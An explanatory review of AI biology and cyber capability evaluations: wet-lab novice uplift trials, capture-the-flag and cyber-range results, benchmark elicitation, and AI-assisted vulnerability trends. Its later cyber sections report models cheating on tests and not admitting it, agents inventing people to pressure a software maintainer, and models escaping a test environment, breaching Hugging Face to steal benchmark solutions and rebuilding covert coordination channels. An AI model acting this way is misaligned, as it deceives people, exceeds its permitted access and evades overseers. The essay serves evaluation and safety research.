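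In November 2026, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent interprets raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that benchmarks built from figures in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Scientists choose those figures because they show something clearly, so a model trained on published papers has seen many clear images and probably far fewer of the failed and confusing ones that laboratories regularly produce.

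DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes the tasks and results. OpenAI and the enzyme design company Ligo collected images, plates of bacterial colonies and instrument readings from real experiments. The agent has to read the data, spot errors and decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion. GPT-6 Astra averaged 66.7% of the available marks when allowed to reason at length, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 43.8%.

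Some of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes were basic. In one task, it correctly identified two different patterns in an image but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. In another, it counted colonies on a plate, missing some and counting some empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% above the reference count. OpenAI also found that the model could improve at checking controls (the comparison samples that show whether an experiment worked) and at using the context of an experiment.

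These problems do not extend to all laboratory data. On Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), where agents carry out investigations in computational biology, GPT-6 Astra scored 79.3% and the best model 81.1%. The two benchmarks have different marking schemes, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they are consistent with models doing better when the evidence is already in a form a computer can process than when they have to look at a plate.

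A student who could not count colonies would be unlikely to beat virologists on questions about failed experiments, because people usually learn the simpler task first. Models did not learn in that order, so a model can make basic mistakes even if its expert-level score on VCT is accurate.

### What good advice leaves to the user

These tests show that models can often give better written advice than an expert would produce in half an hour, and that novices can get much of that advice from them. This is true whether the model reasons its way to the advice or recalls it. It is therefore hard to defend a threat model in which novices fail only because they have nobody to ask.

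Beating experts is a much lower standard than being reliable. The best open model got at least one statement wrong in 44% of VCT questions. Suppose a novice needs ten pieces of advice, and each has a 91% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 39%. The novice can improve these odds by asking again when something fails, but only if they notice the failure and describe it accurately.

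Novices are poor judges of whether an answer is right. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants with models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely confident. A mistake that would lose one mark on a written test can waste weeks of work in a laboratory, and the user may not know which step caused the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that models in a 2025 laboratory trial often gave incorrect advice, although newer models are more accurate.

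The mistakes on BioBasicsBench do not provide an inability argument either, because how much a weakness matters depends on whether the user can make up for it. If a model miscounts colonies, the person holding the plate can count them. A novice cannot as easily correct the model when it misjudges whether a control has worked, because that judgement is one of the things they needed help with.

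## Why did expert-level scores not carry over to the laboratory?

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that models' high scores on virology questions left open whether a novice could use the models to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this, a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, about half of them with AI models to help. On the trial's main measure, the novices with AI models did no better than the others.

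### Eight weeks at the bench

People with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques could not take part. About four in five participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

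The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff taught them only how to work safely. For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions, so they had to find a method, pick supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked but could not ask anyone for help. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

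The five tasks used low-risk materials and together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
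| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to models would occur about 76% of the time.

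People with models did better at four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, with a P value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at that task, against 62.5% of those without, and this difference was significant. People with models also succeeded at it about six days sooner on average.

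Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with AI models was ahead at every step except the last step of the DNA task. These 21 leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because everyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI models helped people get further. The AI models probably helped people start tasks and keep going.

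### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that with numbers this small, one or two lucky participants can change the result. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have had the higher completion rate, 7.8% to 6.6%.

The researchers expected 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them to finish, and they recruited enough participants to detect a difference of that size. Far fewer did, so the trial could easily miss a real effect. If models had doubled a novice's odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

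The trial therefore measured how often novices finish more precisely than how much models help them. Four of 77 people finished, and a standard calculation puts the true rate between 2% and 13%. So novices like these rarely finish within eight weeks, even with the models of mid-2025. The models' effect is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the completion rate without models, so it includes both a large reduction and the roughly twofold improvement the researchers had planned for. A doubling might matter a great deal if many people were trying.

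To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They assumed that the effects on different tasks are related, so that each task provides some information about the others, and they allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI assistance would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that the effect is positive is about 86%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The team planned this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a test chosen in advance.

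Multiplying the success rates for the separate tasks would also have given less than half the true completion rate for all three core tasks. If success at the DNA task had been unrelated to success at the virus task, about four people across the two groups would have been expected to succeed at both, and so at most about four to complete all three. Nine people completed all three, because some people were better at laboratory work in general and so tended to succeed at more than one task.

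An attacker's circumstances would be easier than the participants' in some ways and harder in others. The participants could not study at home, consult anyone or continue after August. But they had a fully equipped laboratory, and they did not have to buy supplies or join the stages into one continuous process. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of what a model could make possible.

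### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, none of whom knew the outcome. The median forecast was that 12% of people without models and 27% of people with them would complete the core tasks.

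The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual completion rates, with medians of 30% without models and 40% with them. The superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. But the virologists were closer to the trial's pooled estimate of the relative increase, since they expected models to raise the completion rate by only about a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between them are uncertain.

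The forecasters also estimated the chance that, in 2028, people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least a trillion dollars of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of people with models finished, compared with 5% of those without. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7%. They evidently considered laboratory skill relevant, but thought much of the risk depended on other things. They also considered such a result unlikely. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with models would finish in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They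 made these forecasts before anyone had looked closely at where the participants with models had gone wrong.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

A smaller study had suggested a larger effect. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology lab to carry out a common three-day laboratory procedure. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

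One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt, bringing the totals to four with the model and two without, although the paper gives the total without the model as three. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell what the model contributed. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and say it was too small to give a statistically significant result.

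The study's observations are more useful than its counts. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that could handle speech and video, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. It may have been relying on what it had learned about machines in general instead of looking at the one in the room. The problem seemed to disappear with o1, but participants complained that its long answers slowed the work down.

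### One step, counted twice

The DNA task was the only one at which people with models did worse, and the original data seemed to explain why. Participants first had to choose the right items from a supplied set and decide how to combine them, which they could do entirely on a computer. Then they had to do the work by hand.

Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials for this task, and the original coding recorded 56 of them as requesting the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56, about 21%, went on to complete the task. It looked as if the models had got nearly everyone through the intellectual part, and most had then failed at the manual part. A text-based model can do little about poor manual skills, so a reader might have concluded that better models would make little difference.

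In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, went back to the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They found that many of the 56 had requested the correct items among several others. The notebooks showed that, in their last attempt, 27 of the 60 people who had requested materials used the wrong items, and another four chose the right items but a method that would not work. Only the remaining 29 made a choice that could have succeeded.

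| People with models, DNA task | Original coding | Coding from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made a workable choice | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Failed because of their choice | 4 | 31 |
| Failed after a workable choice | 44 | 17 |
| Success rate after a workable choice | 21% | 41% |

The participants' final results are the same in both columns, but the apparent bottleneck differs. Among people who had requested materials, the manual stage accounted for 44 of the 48 failures in the original coding and 17 in the new one.

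Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what an AI safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. The original coding measured whether a request included the right items. This supports the claim that participants had the right items available, but not that they knew which ones to use. A multiple-choice exam would have the same fault if it gave full marks to a student who ticked every box. The Virology Capabilities Test avoids this with all-or-nothing marking.

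Rodriguez and colleagues say that the manual success rate could be as high as 41%, because they cannot know how the other 31 people would have done with a workable choice. Those who chose well may also have been more careful or able than the rest, in which case the others would probably have succeeded less often. If the 41% did hold for everyone who requested materials, about 25 of the 77 people with models (32%) would have completed the task. That is twice as many as did, and well above the 18% of people who succeeded with the internet alone, but the estimate is generous and most of the group would still have failed.

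The team chose this step partly because they expected models to be good at it and could check the answers easily. It was a sensible place to look for bad advice, but the finding may not apply to the other tasks, such as producing the virus, where advice may have mattered less. The new counts cover only people who had models, so they can't show on their own whether models were better or worse than the internet at this step.

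### Why strong models gave weak advice

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may explain part of the trial's low uplift. The mid-2025 models made several serious errors that the 2026 models no longer make, and performed much worse when prompts were badly written.

The trial's report noted that models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task. People with models first requested materials sooner than people without them, but requested the correct materials at a similar rate. The step-by-step counts did not show how many people went on to use the wrong materials.

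Models that could beat virologists at troubleshooting got this more routine step wrong. As with the miscounted colonies on BioBasicsBench, an expert-level score was poor evidence that a model had simpler skills.

How people asked for help may also have mattered. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the details needed to answer them. A novice may leave out an essential detail and not notice that the answer is wrong. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, novices using models from the same period made their largest gain on a DNA design problem, but they received it as a clear written question, whereas participants in the laboratory first had to work out what to ask.

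Using the models more did not seem to help. Hong and colleagues could make this comparison only for the cell task, where people who exchanged more text with models or uploaded more pictures were not significantly more likely to succeed. Forty percent of the group never uploaded a picture. Over the weeks, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without them became more confident that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

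These findings suggest that the uplift was small because the models sometimes lacked the right answer and sometimes might have given it if asked a better question. Newer models may reduce both problems if they make fewer mistakes and need less skilful prompting. But people can still fail to use good advice, as they often did in the Scale AI and SecureBio study.

### Is tacit knowledge a lasting barrier?

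Before the reanalysis, some people took the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, while others thought the models weren't good enough yet. The reanalysis supports the second view for one step of one task, but it doesn't settle the larger dispute, partly because people use "tacit knowledge" to mean several different things.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, distinguish three kinds:

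- **Weak** tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down, but that people often leave unwritten or that is hard to find.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is in the body, like the muscle memory of a practised pianist.
- **Communal** tacit knowledge is spread across a group whose members have developed ways of working together.

Those who see a lasting barrier point to how people learn laboratory skills. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that these skills come from hands-on mentorship and that even reading the whole internet is no substitute. They include remembering how things should feel or look, which she says delicate procedures depend on. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) also gives less weight to scores on computer benchmarks than to what a person can do at the bench, where many small decisions are never written down.

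Since the 1980s, people have warned that successive new technologies would let untrained groups make biological weapons. Scholars of past weapons programmes reply that access to technology was rarely the main obstacle. The programmes had more trouble building up experience, keeping it, and getting people with different specialities to work together. This argument mainly concerns weak and communal knowledge, so it could be right even if manual skills turned out to be easy to learn.

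Jia and colleagues, scientists at SecureBio, accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices and often takes years to develop, but they object that people lump it together with basic skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn the manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Following a whole procedure in order, or recognising common failures, takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical subjects in 2022, and that 7,500 students enter one international biology competition each year.

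Those figures show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but most of them had teachers. The trial is better evidence about learning alone. More than half of the people with only the internet grew cells to the required standard, and Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that the task is hard without a mentor. Participants could learn the physical skills by watching video demonstrations and practising until it worked, rather than by standing beside an expert. Among those who succeeded, people with models typically needed three attempts and people without them needed four. So a model may reduce the practice needed even if it cannot convey the feel of the work.

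The virus task gives more support to the view that there is a barrier. Only 18% of people with models and 12% of those without succeeded at it, though they had to get through the cell task first. The trial provides little evidence about communal knowledge, because participants worked alone in a laboratory that others had set up.

Jia and colleagues' own division makes the barrier less reassuring. They consider expert judgement the hardest part for novices, and much of that judgement is weak tacit knowledge, which someone could in principle write down. Models are most likely to have learned this kind from text, and their troubleshooting scores suggest that they already have a lot of it. If so, a novice could get the manual skill from practice and part of the judgement from a model, without the years of training that normally provide both.

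Whether that would be enough depends on which skills a harmful task needs. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that some expert judgement may be hard to acquire but unnecessary. The rest of their case relies heavily on this claim. The public trials can't test it directly because they use harmless tasks, which may require more or less judgement than dangerous ones. SecureBio's two contributions are not fully independent of each other, since Nelly Mak is an author on both the reanalysis and the essay on tacit knowledge.

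As of early December 2026, no published trial of this size seemed to have given novices the newer models in a real laboratory. *When AI outgrows our best scientists* says that SecureBio is doing research on controlled uplift studies. A repeat of the Active Site trial could help separate the explanations. If bad advice was the main obstacle in the DNA task, many more people with models should make a workable choice, and their success rate should rise from 16% towards a third. If most of them choose correctly and still fail, manual skill will seem to be the main obstacle.

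## What do cyber evaluations show when a model takes an unplanned route?

In the laboratory trial, people had to carry out a model's advice by hand. An AI agent can use a computer directly and do most of the work of a cyberattack itself, so cyber testers can watch it attempt the task instead of grading its advice. Sometimes it reaches its goal in a way the testers had not planned for, and they have to decide how much weight to give that result.

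### Flags and simulated networks

In capture-the-flag tasks, a model hacks into a simulated system to find a hidden piece of text. The tasks come from competitions for people, which group them by speciality. One task might require reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code), while another might require attacking a website. Someone who is good at one can be very bad at the other.

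AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* grades tasks by the experience a person would need. Apprentice-level tasks need less than a year of experience and expert-level tasks typically need ten or more years, so "apprentice" here means someone less experienced than it does in the safety case template for cyberattacks.

These tasks isolate a skill by leaving out most of what real work involves. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, point out that each task always contains a flaw and that the solver always knows how to reach it. In a large real system, much of the work is finding the right place to look.

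A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent has to complete many steps to reach its goal. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and has 32 steps, so it tests planning and persistence as well as technical skill. It is still easier than a real attack because the agent starts with access to the network and nobody defends it.

If an agent stalls partway through a cyber range, its record does not show why. AISI notes that the agent may lack the technical skill for the next step or may be unable to keep a long plan going. The difference matters to an inability argument because an attacker who is good at planning could make up for the agent's weak planning, but might not be able to make up for its lack of technical skill.

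### How long a task can a model finish alone?

The best models succeeded at under 9% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and about half by 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In 2025, a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, instead measures tasks by how long they would take a human expert. The institute timed experts on just over a third of its capture-the-flag tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then worked out the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

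In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate had been a doubling every eight months. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks rated at eight hours or more on every attempt. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, or nearly two years at the February rate, but Anthropic released the two Claude models a little over six months apart.

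Those six tasks are the only ones of that length in the set, and the longest takes 12 hours. The set therefore cannot show where Mythos Preview starts to fail, and it is little help in ranking the stronger models released since. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) to keep results comparable over time. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a task length.

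Models also improved on the ranges, where AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

By May 2026, the leading models failed very few of the expert tasks in this set, which leaves little basis for an argument that rests on such failures. Developers can still make that argument for weaker models, and they could make it for stronger ones by writing harder tests. In both cases, the argument depends on how far a failure can be trusted as evidence.

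### The score that rose from 5% to 100%

In 2024, Meta published a set of cyber tests called CyberSecEval 2. In one group of tests, a model had to exploit a flaw in how a small program used memory. It received the full source code and had to reply immediately with only an answer in a fixed format. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1. Meta's researchers concluded that current language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

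Glazunov and Brand thought this setup was unrealistically hard, since a human expert would form an idea, test it and try again. They let models reason in writing, run short programs, observe the target program as it ran, and have their answers checked automatically. To separate the effect of these tools from that of extra attempts, they also repeated Meta's original prompt up to 20 times.

| Model | Original prompt, 1 try | Original prompt, 20 tries | With tools, 1 try | With tools, 20 tries |
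|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Extra attempts alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only to 0.20, all of it from partial credit. The tools made most of the difference, partly because the model no longer had to do exact calculations itself. Meta's original test required these calculations without a calculator, and language models of the time did them badly. The test therefore marked models down for lacking a skill that no attacker needs, since a human attacker would use a computer.

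The poor setup also hid differences between models. With the original prompt and one try, all four models scored between 0.00 and 0.02. With tools, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.04, because only the stronger models could use them well. A developer relying on the first scores would have thought the much more capable GPT-4 Turbo was no more dangerous than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Small changes to the prompt also affected scores. The original prompt didn't include the fact that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 tries rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

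This did not make GPT-4 Turbo dangerous. Glazunov and Brand called its vulnerability research "rather basic" and thought models needed substantial progress before they could help security researchers much. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, also thinks the model lacked dangerous cyber abilities, but says Meta's reasoning was wrong. A developer who reasons this way will eventually reach a false conclusion. A safety margin would have helped here only if it had allowed for a twentyfold error.

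Benchmarks can also overstate what a model can do. Meta's benchmark understated what GPT-4 Turbo could do with ordinary tools, but in a second group of its tests, Glazunov and Brand found that some programs had a much easier solution than the intended one. When they removed it, the model's score over 20 tries fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

Testers now routinely give models tools, but elicitation is still a problem because computing costs money. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate …* describes a newer AISI study in which larger computing budgets raised agents' success rates by up to 25%, with notable gains in cyber tasks. Agents also need more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer. A fixed budget is therefore most likely to cause false failures on the longest tasks, and an argument about expert attacks depends on those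 tasks.

### Breaking the rules of the test

Removing the easier solution from Meta's programs closed one unintended route, but an agent with tools can look for others. AISI's capture-the-flag tasks have rules about which systems a model may attack and how. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as breaking those rules or going outside the task's scope to reach the goal by an unintended route. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the analysis covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs.

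AISI had another language model read the full record of each run to find these attempts. The institute checked this monitor against examples found by people, but the monitor may have missed some attempts, so the true rates could be higher. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones. When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

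If a model cheats successfully and nobody notices, its score overstates the tested skill. AISI reviews the records by hand to prevent this and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. But cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol significantly affected METR's evaluation of the model.

Marking a cheating run as a failure corrects the score for the tested skill, but it can discard evidence about danger. How much evidence is lost depends on what the model did. Some models searched the internet for a published solution, which reveals little about a real attack because there is no published solution for breaking into a company's network. Others attacked a computer that was not the target. This is also hacking, and it counts as cheating only because the testers prohibited it, which a criminal would have no reason to respect.

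An inability argument would therefore need a record of whether the model solved the task as intended and a record of what it achieved by any means. The second record must separate attempts from successes. AISI's percentages count attempts, so they show that models try other routes but not whether they can complete them.

In one case, AISI accidentally set an impossible task. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually tried to get into the testing systems through a service outside the institute, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems. An ordinary scoring system would have recorded this run as a failure.

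AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a more serious case. The institute ran a challenge on two ranges 122 times, with seven models, open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet. Nine of those ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs.

In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. The task was to break into a simulated network and was designed to measure technical skills, but the agent turned to deceiving people, a different skill that human attackers also use. In some runs, faulty instructions had led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but other agents behaved this way even with the instructions they needed.

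The deception failed, so it does not prove that the agent could have reached its goal this way. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. A test of technical skills alone would not have measured the agent's ability to deceive, on which the result depended.

### When the test solutions were on a real server

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had succeeded at something similar. OpenAI (2026) was testing several models together, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of advanced exploitation. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse in order to measure their maximum capability. The test environment had no direct internet access.

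The models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in other software OpenAI was using, and moved through the company's research systems until they reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions to the benchmark. They then broke into its systems and took test solutions from a live database. Staff at both companies noticed unusual activity, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion.

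Evaluators should discard the ExploitGym scores, because a model that copies a solution has not shown that it can solve the problem. But to get those solutions, the models had to do much of what a cyber evaluation tries to measure, and they did it against real companies without a tester telling them where the flaws were.

The incident therefore provides evidence that the ranges could not provide, and in this case one success was enough to show that the danger exists. AISI had said in May that its results left open how well models' abilities would carry over to real, defended systems. OpenAI concluded that they do, and that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code.

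OpenAI says the models used a substantial amount of computing to get out, but a single incident doesn't show how often they could do it again. Because several models took part, it also doesn't show that any one of them could have done it alone. The models were caught, so the incident is better evidence that they can break in than that they can stay hidden.

Closing the routes one at a time had not worked. CSIS cites a timeline in which OpenAI discovered, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that models in training were using shared systems to coordinate and cheat on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days agents had rebuilt their means of communication, which they later used in the attack.

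An argument based on exploit scores could mislead if a model rarely solves the set problems but can get the answers by attacking something else. Strict marking would give that model a low score, which the developer could then present as evidence that it was unable to carry out an attack, even though the test record showed it doing so.

### Espionage with ordinary tools

An attacker may not need new flaws like those the OpenAI models found. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that the attackers got into a handful of them.

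Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It scouted networks, looked for flaws, tried stolen login details and sorted through stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from scouting to attack and the choice of what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that others have doubted the estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace, number and pattern of requests, which at their peak came several times a second. Claude clearly did a great deal, but the percentage gives little indication of how hard the work was, so it does not measure Claude's share of the skill involved. The group had also built software that divided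 each attack into small jobs, handed them to copies of Claude and tracked their progress, and the estimate may not count the effort of building it.

Claude also frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as claiming to have login details that did not work. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

An unreliable model can still be useful to an attacker if each attempt takes little time and money. If an attack has a 10% chance of success on any one target, and the outcomes are independent, an attacker who tries 30 targets has about a 96% chance of getting into at least one. A spy who needs one particular network gains much less from this than a criminal who will take any victim.

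The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Its own development work was mostly connecting those tools to Claude. Claude wrote code to exploit flaws it found in particular targets, but Anthropic describes the reliance on advanced exploit development as minimal and concludes that cyber capability increasingly comes from coordinating ordinary resources.

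This casts doubt on a claim Anthropic made earlier in 2025. Stein-Perlman quotes the company as saying that consistent success at a type of difficult exploit challenge was "likely a minimum requirement for models to meaningfully assist in cyber operations". Anthropic reasoned that real systems run more complex software than the challenges and are better at resisting repeated intrusion. On this view, a model that failed the challenges could be ruled out as a serious danger.

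The claim depends on the assumption that every route to a useful attack needs the tested skill, but the campaign needed little of it. Claude mostly did competent, routine work quickly against many targets at once. People find this hard for different reasons than they find expert exploits hard. A large team of ordinary hackers could do the same work, but an attacker would have to recruit and pay them.

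The campaign is an imperfect counterexample because Anthropic does not say how the version of Claude used in it scored on those challenges, and that version might have passed them. The campaign is also weak evidence about novices, because the attackers were well-resourced professionals who could choose targets, build the software and recognise false results. Anthropic thinks less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale, but the campaign did not test that.

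Other companies, by contrast, reported models that did well on expert tasks but did not explain why those models were still safe. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI said its models did not do well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges to be dangerous. One of its systems, Deep Research, had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score it would have considered dangerous.

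### More known flaws, but not as many more attacks

The public register of software flaws gained 48,196 entries in 2025, according to Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat*. The total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by 18 November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). AI appears to account for much of the increase. If models are now good at finding flaws, one might expect attacks to have increased just as fast.

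*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares these entries with evidence of real attacks collected by the security firm VulnCheck. In the first half of 2026, there were 45% more new entries than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws newly known to have been exploited. Exploited flaws were equal to 1.4% of new entries, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, almost the same number as in earlier half-years.

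Flaws that AI helped to find were no more likely than others to be exploited. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 such flaws in Garrity's data, or 1.3%. Many of the people searching with AI are defenders, who can report a flaw and have it fixed. An attacker who finds one still has to choose a target that has it, get in and do something worthwhile once inside. If those steps are what limits attacks, finding many more flaws makes little difference.

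A low share is not reassuring by itself, because the number of exploited flaws can still rise when the total is growing rapidly. The gap between 45% and 10% in the first half of the year is better evidence that attacks have not kept pace, but it may shrink. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, so many flaws published in 2026 have had little time to appear in the figures.

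The number of exploited flaws already appears to be rising. Google counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. If the rate holds, the 2026 total will be about two thirds higher than 2025's. Google's totals are much smaller than VulnCheck's, so the two evidently count differently. Neither measures harm, because an attacker can use one flaw against thousands of victims, and an attacker who logs in with a stolen password may not need a software flaw.

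Google attributes the rise to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws, not to an increase in previously unknown ones. Its researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI work out a flaw from its published fix than to discover a new one. A model that fails every test of discovering new flaws could still help with this, endangering organisations that have not yet installed the fix.

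## Does taking away the knowledge take away the capability?

An attacker who works from a published fix uses knowledge someone has already written down. If a model's dangerous abilities also come mostly from text in its training data, a developer should be able to remove them by removing that text. But if the model can work out the answer, look it up or use a tool, it should keep the ability. A fair test requires training the same model with and without the text, which is expensive, and few developers have published such a comparison.

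### Models that never read the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, with the same design and the same amount of text. But they filtered some of the training data to remove documents about biology that people could misuse.

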